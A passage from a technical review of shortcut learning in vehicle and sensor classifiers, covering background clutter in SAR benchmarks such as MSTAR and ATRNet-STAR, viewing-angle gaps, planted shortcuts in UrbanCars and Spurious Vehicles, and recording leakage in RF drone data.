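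A vehicle appears in such an image as a cluster of bright points, where metal surfaces and corners reflect strongly. The vehicle also blocks the radar beam from reaching the ground behind it, which leaves a dark shadow. The rest of the image is clutter, the radar return from the ground around the vehicle. All three change with the depression angle, which is how far below the horizontal the radar beam points. On flat ground, the shadow's length is 3.7 times the vehicle's height at 15° but only equal to it at 45°.

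MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) was a US military research programme. Its public data set contains small images of ten military vehicles, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer, each centred in its image. In the standard test, networks train on images taken at 17° and classify images taken at 15°. Modern networks score about 99%.

MSTAR's training and test images have similar backgrounds as well as the same types of vehicle. According to *NUDT4MSTAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), MSTAR covered three grassland sites, but most of the public images come from one of them. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that all the images of one vehicle type often have the same background. Radar returns can vary even within a single field, because they depend on the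 height, density and water content of the grass. Nobody outside the programme can say exactly how each vehicle type came to have its own background, because the relevant details of the collection are not public.

### Hiding the vehicle, the shadow or the ground

Schumacher and Rosenbach reported in 2004, and Schumacher and Schiller confirmed in 2005, that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using background clutter that was identical in the training and test images. They warned against expecting similar scores in real conditions. This history comes from *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, a preprint by Shaya (2026) that also contains the most thorough recent experiments. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone and reached over 40% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

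Those results show that the clutter contains information about the class, but a network trained on whole images might still ignore it. *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, 2021) tested this by training a network on whole MSTAR images and then blacking out parts of the test images.

| Visible in the test image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow and clutter | 98% |
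| Vehicle and clutter | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

On average, hiding the clutter reduced the network's accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but the results varied widely between vehicles. The network recognised the ZSU, a Soviet anti-aircraft vehicle, 99% of the time from the vehicle alone. It recognised the BTR-70, a personnel carrier, 70% of the time from the clutter alone, but only 5% of the time from the vehicle and its shadow without the clutter.

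These figures probably exaggerate the network's dependence on clutter. A large black area is unlike anything in the training images, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the blacking out itself. One class also inflates the clutter-only average. The network labelled 97% of the ZIL truck images correctly from clutter alone, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that "ZIL" may be its default label for uncertain cases. Without that class, the average would be about 14%, not far above chance. They also point out that some of the radar signal bounces between the vehicle and the ground before it returns, so the area around a vehicle can carry information about its shape.

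### Dividing the credit between regions

It is hard to give a single number for the importance of clutter because its effect depends on which other regions are already visible. In the table, adding clutter to the vehicle and its shadow raises accuracy by 65 points, but adding it to the shadow alone raises accuracy by only 11. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) handles this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among players, which here are the three regions of the image. A region's Shapley value is the average improvement when that region is revealed, taken over all six orders in which the regions can be revealed one at a time.

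If v is the network's result with only the listed regions visible, and V, S and C stand for vehicle, shadow and clutter, the value for clutter is

φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(V,C) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(S,C) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(V,S,C) − v(V,S)]

The accuracies in the table can illustrate this, assuming that the network would score 10% on a completely black image. Clutter then gets ⅓(23 − 10) + ⅙(65 − 34) + ⅙(27 − 16) + ⅓(98 − 33) = 33 points. The same calculation gives 41.5 points for the vehicle and 13.5 for the shadow. The three add up to the 88-point difference in accuracy between a black image and a complete one, so clutter's share is 38%.

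Li and colleagues applied the method to the network's score for the correct class instead of its accuracy, and they replaced hidden regions with weak random noise instead of black. They averaged five runs for each of eight networks.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Vehicle | Shadow | Clutter | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 44.5% | 19.6% | 35.9% | 95.7% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 53.2% | 19.7% | 27.1% | 97.2% |
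| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 40.8% | 28.2% | 31.0% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 38.2% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 33.0% | 32.8% | 34.2% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 | 34.5% | 26.1% | 39.4% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 36.5% | 25.7% | 37.8% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 27.4% | 23.0% | 49.7% | 98.2% |

In the four largest networks, clutter contributed more than the vehicle did. These included the two networks with the highest test accuracy, so a developer choosing by MSTAR score would have picked a network that relied more on clutter than on the vehicle. When Li and colleagues followed A-ConvNet through training, clutter's share rose early, which fits the tendency of networks to learn easy cues first.

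The exact shares depend on how the score is defined. Peng and colleagues measured three of the same architectures using normalised confidence. For two of them, their results were within two percentage points of Li and colleagues' results, but for A-ConvNet they found a clutter share of 24% instead of 36%.

### Giving every class the same signal-to-clutter ratio

Li and colleagues also looked for the property of the clutter that indicated the class. One candidate was the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle, m_V, with that of the surrounding ground, m_C:

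SCR = 20 log₁₀(m_V / m_C) decibels

In MSTAR this ratio differs from class to class, and the differences are similar in the training and test sets. For the four classes with the lowest ratios, the vehicle's contribution in A-ConvNet was negative, meaning the network did better when noise replaced the vehicle.

The ratio depends on the vehicle as well as the ground, since a vehicle that reflects strongly has a high ratio in any field. The images that Li and colleagues used were also rescaled to a fixed brightness range, so a brighter vehicle can make the ground look darker, as in the invented radar simulator described earlier. A network may therefore get some information about the vehicle from the clutter's brightness. That brightness is still a poor basis for recognition, because the ratio changes when the same vehicle drives onto wetter grass.

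To test whether the ratio caused the reliance on clutter, Li and colleagues gave each image a new ratio, SCR′, drawn at random from the same range for every class, such as 11 to 14 decibels. They did this by multiplying the clutter pixels by

α = 10^((SCR − SCR′)/20)

and leaving the rest of the image unchanged. If an image has a ratio of 17 decibels and the draw is 12, for example, α is 1.78 and the ground becomes 78% brighter. After this change the ratio no longer indicates the class, so the step amounts to matching the distribution of one nuisance variable in measured data.

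The intervention reduced the contribution of clutter, which confirms that the ratio was one of the cues, but the networks with many parameters still relied on clutter. Multiplying every ground pixel by the same number leaves the ground's texture intact, and Li and colleagues concluded that larger networks could memorise that texture better. A developer who matches the brightness of simulated ground across classes could have the same problem if each class keeps its own ground texture.

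### Training networks to ignore clutter

Peng and colleagues tested how much reliance on clutter can reduce accuracy. They trained six networks on MSTAR, then replaced the clutter in the test images with real clutter from elsewhere in the MSTAR collection. Accuracy fell by 48 to 73 percentage points. Cutting around a vehicle leaves an outline, which could explain part of the loss. A second test avoided that problem by changing only the clutter's brightness, and an increase of about 40% lowered accuracy by 35 to 73 points. The networks were trained without random distortion of the images, so they were probably more fragile than those a careful developer would use.

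As a remedy, Peng and colleagues propose showing the network each training image twice, once as recorded and once with the ground clutter replaced by random noise (80% of the time) or a blank background. The network has to classify both versions correctly, and it is penalized when its internal features differ between them, with more weight on the features that differ most. The method needs an outline of the vehicle and its shadow for every training image, but not for the images the network classifies after training.

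Clutter's share of the score fell from between 24% and 44% to below 9% in all six networks, while accuracy on the original test images changed by at most 1.3 points. Replacing the clutter with other real clutter now lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, but brighter clutter still lowered it by 17 to 22 points in three of the networks. The replacement clutter came from the same sensor and programme, so the result doesn't show that the networks would work in a city or with a different radar.

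This method is easier to apply to generated images than to collected ones, because the simulator already determines which pixels belong to the vehicle and its shadow. It can also render the same vehicle on many kinds of ground, instead of filling the gap with noise.

A high MSTAR score is weak evidence that a method ignores clutter. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on MSTAR images cropped to different sizes and found that accuracy fell as more of the background became visible. They therefore treat clutter as interference and add a module designed to give less weight to background features. But Shaya found that a stronger network did slightly better on full images (99.1%) than on images showing only a square around the vehicle (98.5%). When the vehicle and the ground both indicate the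 class, a change in the score does not show which of them the network is using.

### A newer benchmark and new scenes

MSTAR is old and small, so better data might have removed its clutter problem. Liu and colleagues built a much larger set, now called ATRNet-STAR, with 40 types of civilian vehicle at four depression angles in five scenes. To prevent the background problem, they moved the vehicles during collection in the two most complex scenes, a city and a factory. Milligan (2026) argues in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* that features such as centred vehicles and limited clutter make MSTAR artificially easy. In Milligan's preliminary experiments, modest shifts and rotations of the vehicle caused large performance losses on ATRNet-STAR.

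Shaya tested both data sets with a ConvNeXt-Small, an image network pretrained on photographs, and averaged every result over three training runs with different random seeds. In both the training and the test images, Shaya hid either a square around the vehicle or everything outside it. This avoids the problem in Belloni and colleagues' work of showing a network black areas it never saw in training. However, background-only accuracy then measures how much the background can reveal about the class, and a network that sees the whole image might use less of that information.

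The square is the same size for every vehicle in an experiment, so its size doesn't indicate whether the hidden vehicle is a car or a truck. Its position might still help identify the vehicle, because the vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always centred. Shaya therefore trained another set of networks on the outline of the mask, without the radar image.

| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
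|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Position of the mask only | (vehicles centred) | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Chance | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The MSTAR background-only result comes from a frame 16 pixels wide around the edge of the image. A smaller mask that left more ground visible gave almost the same accuracy, 74.9%, so the information is spread throughout the clutter. A small network trained from scratch scored 61.8% on the 16-pixel frame, so the effect doesn't depend on pretraining or a large network.

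In ATRNet-STAR, the mask position and the uneven mix of vehicles across scenes explain very little of the 63.3%. Two of the five scenes contain only 11 of the 40 vehicle types, but they supply only about 8% of the images, so a classifier given only the scene would score about 3%.

The standard test's random split is a more likely cause. It assigns 70% of the images to training and 30% to testing, and images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical. Many test images must therefore closely match a training image of the same vehicle on the same patch of ground. Moving each vehicle to several places during collection would not prevent this, because a network could memorise which vehicle stood in each place. Synthetic data would have the same problem if a developer rendered a few scenes per class from many directions and split the images at random.

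Shadows could also explain some of the background-only score, but probably not much of it. A truck 3 metres high casts a shadow 11 metres long at a depression angle of 15°. In ATRNet-STAR the square extends about 5 or 6 metres from the vehicle's centre, if each pixel covers roughly the radar's resolution of 12 to 15 centimetres, so part of the shadow could remain visible in the background-only images. But if the networks had relied heavily on shadows, some of their accuracy should have carried over to new scenes, where they scored just 6.9%.

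The networks were trained on the two simplest scenes, sandstone and bare soil, then tested on vehicles in the city, the factory and woodland, which were new to them. They scored 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes but 22.8% in the new scenes. Hiding the background raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, with gains in all three. This is the best evidence that networks trained on full images use the background, since removing it should not have helped otherwise.

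Most of the loss remained even when networks saw only the square, with accuracy falling from 94.7% in the training scenes to 30.8% in the new ones. The background may explain some of this drop, because the square is 80 pixels wide and the typical box around a vehicle is only 45, which leaves more than two thirds of the "vehicle only" input outside the box. The vehicle's own radar return may also change near buildings and trees. The 8-point gain is probably a lower limit on the accuracy lost to the background, but these experiments give no evidence that perfect masking would restore the original accuracy.

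### A network pretrained on radar images

SARATR-X learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in hidden parts of them. After Shaya fine-tuned it on the same data, its accuracy on full images was within half a point of the earlier result, although the additional radar images might have been expected to help. Its background-only accuracy was higher than before with every seed, at 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR. In the new scenes, it scored 16.8% on full images and 26.1% with the square alone.

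When only the background is visible, SARATR-X extracts more class information from it than the network pretrained on photographs does. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more, which is slightly stronger than what the experiments directly show. There is little sign of much greater reliance when the vehicle is visible, since hiding the background in new scenes helped SARATR-X by 9.3 points and the other network by 8.0. Shaya suggests that filling in missing patches teaches a network to model ground texture well, but has not tested this. The comparison covers one radar-pretrained network and one way of fine-tuning it.

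### When only some classes lack an angle

The viewing angle can also become a shortcut, even though it changes the appearance of the vehicle itself. Shaya first measured how accurately networks ordinarily classify vehicles seen from an unfamiliar depression angle. Each network trained on 230 images per class, regardless of how many angles those images covered. Average accuracy was 57% when the test angle was 15° from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

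In these experiments, every class lacked training images at the test angle. Reference collections usually cover most vehicles at most angles, with a few gaps. To imitate this, Shaya divided the 40 classes into four sets of ten and withheld the test-angle training images from one set at a time. The ten classes in that set had 230 training images each, all at the first angle. The other thirty each had 115 at the first angle and 115 at the test angle.

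| Training angle → test angle | Accuracy when every class lacks the test angle | Missing classes, when the other 30 have it | The other 30 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

In the last row, the missing classes have as many training images as before, taken at the same angle. Their accuracy falls from 22.4% to 9.0% only because other classes gained images at 60°. No training image taken at 60° shows a missing class, so the network can learn that anything that looks like 60° must be one of the thirty other classes. It assigned 89.5% of the missing classes' images to those thirty, which accounts for about 98% of its errors on them. If it had guessed uniformly among the wrong classes, that share of errors would have been 77%.

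The damage is not visible in the overall score. Across all forty classes, accuracy at 60° rises from 22.4% to about 54%, so a developer who looked only at that score would conclude that the extra images had helped. The damage is small when the angles are close, probably because the vehicle still looks similar enough to recognise. It also varies with which classes are missing, and in the worst case at 60°, accuracy on those classes was 2.7%.

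This is measured data, but filling gaps with a simulator could easily produce the same pattern. If a developer has good 3D models of thirty of forty vehicles and generates the missing angles only for those, the other ten may become harder to recognise at those angles than before. Shaya recommends using the known viewing angle as a safeguard. The system would compare it with the nearest training angle for each candidate class and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

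### Training on simulated radar images

There is much less evidence for networks that train on simulated radar images and classify measured ones. The most relevant public data set is SAMPLE, released in 2019, which pairs measured images of ten MSTAR vehicles with simulated versions. Liu and colleagues note that simulated images differ from measured ones in clutter, in how the vehicles reflect radar, and in speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar images.

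Raeker, Hill and colleagues, in *Improving SAR ATR Using Synthetic Data via Transfer Learning*, tested how well training on simulated SAMPLE images carries over to measured images from the standard MSTAR set. They used the five vehicles found in both datasets, so guessing would give 20%. A network trained only on the simulated images recognised 64.4% of measured MSTAR images taken at 15°. One trained on only about 45 measured images reached 77.2%. Training first on the simulated images and then on the measured ones gave 90.6%. Raeker and colleagues also cite earlier work that scored above 90% after training on simulated SAMPLE images alone. Their own result of 64.4% may be lower because they tested on images from outside SAMPLE.

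They also simulated a larger set of their own from 3D models of all ten MSTAR vehicles. Each class had 1,440 images, showing the vehicle at the same depression angle, from every direction in one-degree steps and in the same four polarisations. Angle and polarisation therefore carried no information about the class, although Raeker and colleagues did not present this as a defence against shortcuts. Pretraining on these images roughly halved the number of measured images needed to reach a given accuracy.

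That saving provides little evidence about shortcuts, because the second stage of training and the final test both used MSTAR images from the same collection. Raeker and colleagues expected these training and test images to match closely in both clutter and vehicles. A network that learned MSTAR's clutter in the second stage would therefore have done better on the test.

They kept only the 500 brightest pixels of each image, which limited this possibility. An image 128 pixels square has 16,384 pixels, so this removes about 97% of it, and most of what remains should belong to the vehicle. The network trained on simulated SAMPLE images still misclassified more than a third of the measured vehicles. Differences in clutter can explain only a small part of those errors, and inaccuracies in the simulated vehicles themselves are a more likely cause.

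## What shortcuts have been found in image classifiers of vehicles?

MSTAR's clutter shortcut arose by accident, and researchers discovered it afterwards. The clearest evidence of shortcuts from camera images comes from data sets that researchers deliberately built so that the background or a nearby object indicates the type of vehicle. This lets them set the strength of the link exactly and then break it, but it doesn't show how often developers create such links by mistake.

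### Two planted shortcuts in UrbanCars

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a data set called UrbanCars to study what happens when a data set contains more than one shortcut. A script makes each image by pasting a photographed car onto a photographed background and adding another object to the car's right. The resulting images are synthetic, although the photographs they combine are real.

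The network classifies each car as an "urban" type, such as a sedan or hatchback, or a "country" type, such as a truck or van. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, while country backgrounds include forest roads and field roads. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, while country objects include cows and horses.

In the training set, the background matches the type of car in 95% of images. The object also matches in 95%, independently of the background, so both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. *GRIT* (2025), which uses the same data, reports that only 10 of the 4,000 training images for each type of car have both the wrong background and the wrong object. In the test set, all the combinations are equally common.

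Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with standard training and measured 97.6% accuracy when they weighted the test groups by their share of the training set. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower on images where only the background was mismatched, 11.2 points lower where only the object was, and 69.2 points lower, at 28.4%, where both were. This last drop barely affects the weighted score because images with both mismatches make up only 0.25% of the training set.

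The combined drop is far more than the sum of the other two, and the log-odds arithmetic from the haze example may explain why. Each cue is as reliable as the haze was, so it contributes 2.9 to the log-odds. If the background points to the wrong type of car and the object to the right one, they cancel out, and the classification depends on the car's shape. If both point to the wrong type, they contribute 5.9 together, and shape would have to be right more than 99.7% of the time to outweigh them.

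### What happens when a developer corrects only one shortcut

Li and colleagues then tried four training methods that use labels for the nuisance variables. One of them, GroupDRO, concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The table gives GroupDRO's accuracies, calculated from the drops that Li and colleagues reported.

| Test images | Standard training | GroupDRO, background labels only | GroupDRO, object labels only | GroupDRO, both labels |
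|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted as in training | 97.6% | 96.0% | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Only the background mismatched | 82.3% | 91.8% | 64.3% | 80.7% |
| Only the object mismatched | 86.4% | 69.1% | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| Both mismatched | 28.4% | 39.5% | 40.8% | 75.2% |

Correcting for the object alone made the network much worse on cars against the wrong background, and correcting for the background alone made it much worse on cars beside the wrong object. The other three methods had the same effect. In all eight comparisons, the drop for the uncorrected cue grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. Li and colleagues compare this effect to the game Whac-A-Mole.

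However, accuracy on images with both cues mismatched rose in all eight comparisons, from about 29% to between 31% and 70%. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how both things can happen at once. In a simplified linear model with independent cues, a group is classified correctly when

s_c + (sum of s_j over matching shortcuts) − (sum of s_j over mismatched shortcuts) > 0

where s_c is the strength of the real cue and s_j the strength of shortcut j. When training data are unlimited, the strength of a cue that is right with probability ρ is ln[ρ/(1 − ρ)], as in the haze example. Once a developer has made a shortcut uninformative, it drops out of both sums.

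When an image has the wrong background and the right object, the object cancels out the background. Without the object shortcut, that help is gone, and the shape of the car must outweigh the background's 2.9 on its own. When both are wrong, removing the object shortcut reduces the opposition to the car's shape from 5.9 to 2.9. The classifier therefore does worse on some groups of images, while its worst case improves.

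A larger drop for the background therefore does not prove that the network has given the background more weight. In Alavi's model, the balance between the remaining cues does not change.

Alavi's model also implies that a developer only has to remove enough shortcuts for the real cue to outweigh the remaining ones combined. If shape is right 97% of the time, it contributes 3.5, so removing either of the UrbanCars shortcuts is enough. If shape is right only 90% of the time, it contributes 2.2, and both must be removed. These thresholds are only a rough guide for image networks, which also rely more on cues that are easy to extract.

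Worst-case accuracy is guaranteed not to fall only when a method removes a shortcut cleanly. CutMix, a common technique that pastes a patch of one training image into another, does not target either cue. In Li and colleagues' tests, it tripled the accuracy drop for mismatched backgrounds, to 45.0 points, and lowered accuracy to about 10% when both cues were mismatched.

### Finding the shortcuts without labels

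Developers often lack labels for nuisance variables, so several methods try to infer them from the mistakes of a briefly trained network. This approach has a weakness on UrbanCars because networks learn the two shortcuts, the background and the object, at different times. After one pass through the training data, the network's answers agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were close to 71%.

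Classifiers may learn the background first because it is easier to extract. *GRIT* measured how far images move in the feature space of CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches pictures to captions, when either the background or the object changes. The average squared distance was nearly four times as large for background changes as for object changes.

Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first misclassified. Which shortcut it reduced depended on how long the first network trained. With one pass over the training data, the background drop fell to 8.1 points but the object drop rose to 13.3. With two passes, the background drop rose to 23.3 points and the object drop fell to 5.3.

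Li and colleagues did much better by swapping backgrounds and objects between images of the two types of car. They trained a separate final layer on each kind of altered image and added a classifier that sets the weight of each layer. Accuracy was 94.6% with only the background mismatched, 94.0% with only the object mismatched and 90.8% with both. The method needs no labels for individual images, but the developer has to know both shortcuts and be able to change them, which is much easier with a generator than with collected photographs.

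Later work has reported good results without that knowledge. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) introduced SPARE, which looks for shortcuts early in training, and *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) introduced a method that looks for recurring visual concepts. The second paper lists worst-group accuracies of 76.9% for SPARE and 80.0% for its own method, against 28.4% for standard training. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports a worst-group accuracy of 71.6% for another method, which has the highest average accuracy it lists. It also marks SPARE as using group labels for training or validation, so SPARE's result may depend partly on such knowledge.

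Alavi's method uses the network's mistakes to suggest possible shortcuts, edits the images to change those features, and retrains the network. On UrbanCars, it did better than methods that use group labels when it could choose from a ready-made library of exact edits, but it was weaker with generated edits.

### Four vehicle types in four environments

UrbanCars includes at least a few images that contradict each shortcut. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) introduces Spurious Vehicles, a data set with no such images. It has 4,096 images generated by FLUX.1-schnell, a text-to-image model, with 256 for each combination of four vehicle types (sedan, minivan, SUV and pickup truck) and four environments (urban, highway, rural and off-road). The prompts specified the vehicle, the environment, and consistent framing and viewing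 angles.

This shortcut was also deliberately built into the data. In the half of the images used for training and validation, each type of vehicle appears in only two environments, which it shares with one other type. In the other half, used for testing, the two pairs of vehicles swap environments. During training, the environment narrows the choice from four types to two, so the network needs features of the vehicle only to distinguish between those two. A network that always relied on the environment to narrow the choice would get every test image wrong.

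After standard training, a pretrained ResNet-50 scored 37.9% overall and 9.5% on its worst group, compared with 25% for guessing. These are averages over only three runs, and the worst-group score had a standard deviation of 11.1 points. Stronger random distortion of the training images reduced overall accuracy to 11.8%, which is so far below guessing that it suggests the environment was leading the network to wrong answers. GroupDRO did not help either, scoring 4.8% on the worst group, because it can only give more weight to groups in the training set.

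The vehicles themselves were not too hard to recognise. When Roder and Schweighofer cut them out and pasted them onto other backgrounds for training, a network of the same kind scored over 95% on the same test images. Changing only the surroundings recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, so most of the shortcut must have been there. A text-to-image model might also alter the vehicle, such as by drawing an off-road sedan with mud on its doors or higher suspension, but cutting out the sedan would preserve those features.

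The test images came from the same text-to-image model as the training images, so these scores do not estimate accuracy on real photographs. They do show how badly a network can fail on combinations the developer never generated, like the trucks in narrow streets described earlier.

### General-purpose models on birds and dogs

A developer might avoid the problem by using a large general-purpose model without training it on the biased images. Roder and Schweighofer tested three such models, but only on birds and dogs, not on Spurious Vehicles. On the composite images of Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 with standard training scored 74.9% on its worst group, while CLIP scored 31.5% and SAM 3, a model that outlines objects named in a prompt, scored 38.0%. Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, scored 70.6% when the prompt included an instruction to ignore the background, and much lower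 without it.

The results were better on Spawrious, a set of generated images of four dog breeds. In a version with the same design as Spurious Vehicles, CLIP scored 79.9% on its worst group, Qwen3-VL 73.8% and SAM 3 64.0%, compared with 51.3% for standard training. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that the models had seen many dogs in training, and that dog breeds have no strong link to particular backgrounds, whereas waterbirds do. Vehicles could resemble either case, since photographs of pickup trucks are common but photographs of sedans on rough tracks probably are not. The bird scores may also be low because "landbird" and "waterbird" are unusual names for a model to match with a picture.

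### Driving simulators

*Seeing is not Believing* (2023) uses the CARLA driving simulator to create a task in which roads are full of vehicles during the day and empty in the evening. The test version reverses this. The paper tests a driving policy, which controls the car, rather than a classifier. But a vehicle detector trained on those scenes could also learn to treat darkness as evidence of an empty road, which would be dangerous at night.

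To show that a detector had accidentally learned a link between brightness and traffic, a developer would have to change the brightness of a scene while keeping the traffic the same.

### How an experiment can isolate an accidental shortcut

Li and colleagues did something similar for a shortcut that nobody had planted, though it involves cardboard boxes, not vehicles. They noticed that many ImageNet training photographs labelled "carton" have Chinese characters across the middle, apparently the watermarks of carton factories, while none in the validation set do. They added a transparent watermark to every validation photograph and changed nothing else.

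Adding the watermark lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Some of that drop could be because the watermark covers part of the object. But accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, which an obstruction cannot explain, so the network must have been using the watermark as evidence for "carton". These results come from real photographs, but the same watermarks appear in LAION, the public collection of captioned images discussed earlier, so a text-to-image model trained on it could plausibly reproduce them on generated cartons.

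### Using saliency maps to alter synthetic vehicles

A study of infrared images comes closer to a working military system but does not include a test of this kind. In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) trained a detector, which locates each vehicle as well as classifying it. They used night-time video from a mid-wave infrared camera, which records heat, at distances of 1,000 to 2,000 metres. The eight classes were a pickup truck, an SUV and six Soviet-designed military vehicles: the BTR-70, BRDM-2, BMP-2, T-72, ZSU-23-4 and 2S3.

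Because neighbouring video frames are almost identical, a random split would have caused the same problem as in ATRNet-STAR. Mital and colleagues avoided it by training on some vehicle orientations and testing on others, roughly a quarter turn away. They then added 9,000 synthetic images of the test orientations to the training data, rendered from 3D models in the Unity game engine.

They measured mAP50, the mean of the average precision over all classes. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. The mAP50 was 90.0% with real images alone and 94.6% with the synthetic images added. To improve it further, they made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that contribute most to a decision. They used SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, the quantity that the radar researchers calculated for vehicle, shadow and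 clutter. The maps suggested two confusions.

| Confusion | Likely cause on the saliency maps | Change to the 3D model | mAP50 after this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUV mistaken for BTR-70 | The SUV's hot bonnet resembles the BTR-70's hot exhaust | Less shiny bodywork, closer to the real SUV | 95.7% |
| ZSU-23-4 mistaken for BTR-70 | The ZSU-23-4's hot engine panel resembles the same exhaust | Much darker engine panel, less like the real vehicle | 95.7% |

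With both changes, mAP50 reached 96.1%. The first change reduced the number of SUVs mistaken for BTR-70s from 57 to 24. The same changes also helped two larger versions of the detector, although the largest did better with only the SUV changed.

These results mostly concern details that were missing or misleading in the synthetic vehicles. A hot bonnet is part of the SUV, so mistaking it for an exhaust is an ordinary confusion between similar objects, not a shortcut based on the background or the lighting. The shiny bodywork is more ambiguous. If reflections appeared only on the synthetic SUV, the detector could have learned to expect them on every SUV seen from the side, which would be a shortcut based on a rendering artefact. Mital and colleagues did not test for this, and their results would look much the same if the smoother surface had only hidden useful detail.

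Heat could also be a shortcut. The vehicles were driving in circles while the camera recorded them, so their engines were presumably warm, and a detector that recognises the BTR-70 by its hot exhaust might miss one that has been parked overnight. Testing the detector on cold vehicles would show whether it does.

The saliency maps also give some evidence that the detector relied on the background. With real training images alone, the area inside the box around the vehicle received 39% of the measured contribution. This share rose to 54% when Mital and colleagues added the synthetic images, and the detector mistook the background for a vehicle much less often. But the synthetic images also introduced the missing orientations, so the detector may have focused more on the vehicles simply because it could now recognise them. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to change the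 ground behind the vehicles without changing the vehicles or their orientations.

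## Which other sensor classifiers learned the recording conditions?

Sensors for sound, vibration and radio usually produce long recordings, which researchers cut into thousands of short segments. Segments of one recording normally have the same label. They also share the same background noise, individual machine and sensor position, so a classifier can find the label by recognising the recording. A random split puts segments of the same recording in both the training and test sets, much as it did with neighbouring views of a vehicle in ATRNet-STAR. This is a form of data leakage, in which test samples share something with the training samples that new inputs will not.

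### Radio signals from drones and other transmitters

Most consumer drones stay in radio contact with their operators, so a receiver on the ground can detect a drone and recognise its type from those signals. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, first simulated how a classifier of these signals can memorise recordings. Each simulated segment consists of 20 numbers. One differs slightly between two drone types and allows at most 65% accuracy. The other 19 contain random noise plus an offset that stays the same throughout a recording, as interference or reflections from nearby buildings might. Shulman generated eight recordings of each type, with 50 segments per recording, and trained a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees.

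| Strength of the offset, relative to the noise | Accuracy, random split of segments | Accuracy, whole recordings held out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.8% | 61.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 49.7% |

With a strong offset, the classifier scores perfectly on the random split but performs at chance on new recordings. The shortcut also kept the forest from learning the one useful feature.

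Shulman drew the offsets from the same distribution for both types of drone, so across all possible recordings they carry no information about the type. The link exists only because there are so few recordings. A theorem by Thomas Cover gives the probability that a flat boundary can separate N randomly placed recordings by label when the offset has p dimensions:

C(N, p) = 2^(1−N) × [sum of (N−1 choose k) for k = 0 to p−1]

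With p = 19, this probability is 1 for up to 19 recordings and ½ for 38. A random forest can learn more complicated boundaries. With 64 recordings and an offset twice as strong as the noise, it still scored 97.2% on the random split but 54.3% on new recordings. The same could happen with the few rendered scenes per class described earlier, even if their settings had the same distribution in every class.

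Shulman then tested measured signals from DroneRF, a public set of staged recordings of three drones. Published accuracies on it are generally close to 100%, according to *Robust Low-Cost Drone Detection and Classification in Low SNR Environments* (2024). Only the Parrot AR and the Parrot Bebop had more than one independent recording, and each had four. On a random split of segments, Shulman's classifier distinguished these two with a macro-F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the classes) of 0.74. When Shulman held out one whole recording at a time, the score fell to 0.46, about what guessing would give.

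Eight recordings are very few, and the held-out recording may also differ from the others in the drone's operating mode. *A Two-Dimensional Deep Network for RF-based Drone Detection and Identification* (2023) reports that each of these drones in DroneRF was operated in several modes, such as hovering and recording video. If each recording covers one mode, the classifier also had to recognise a drone in a mode that was absent from its training data.

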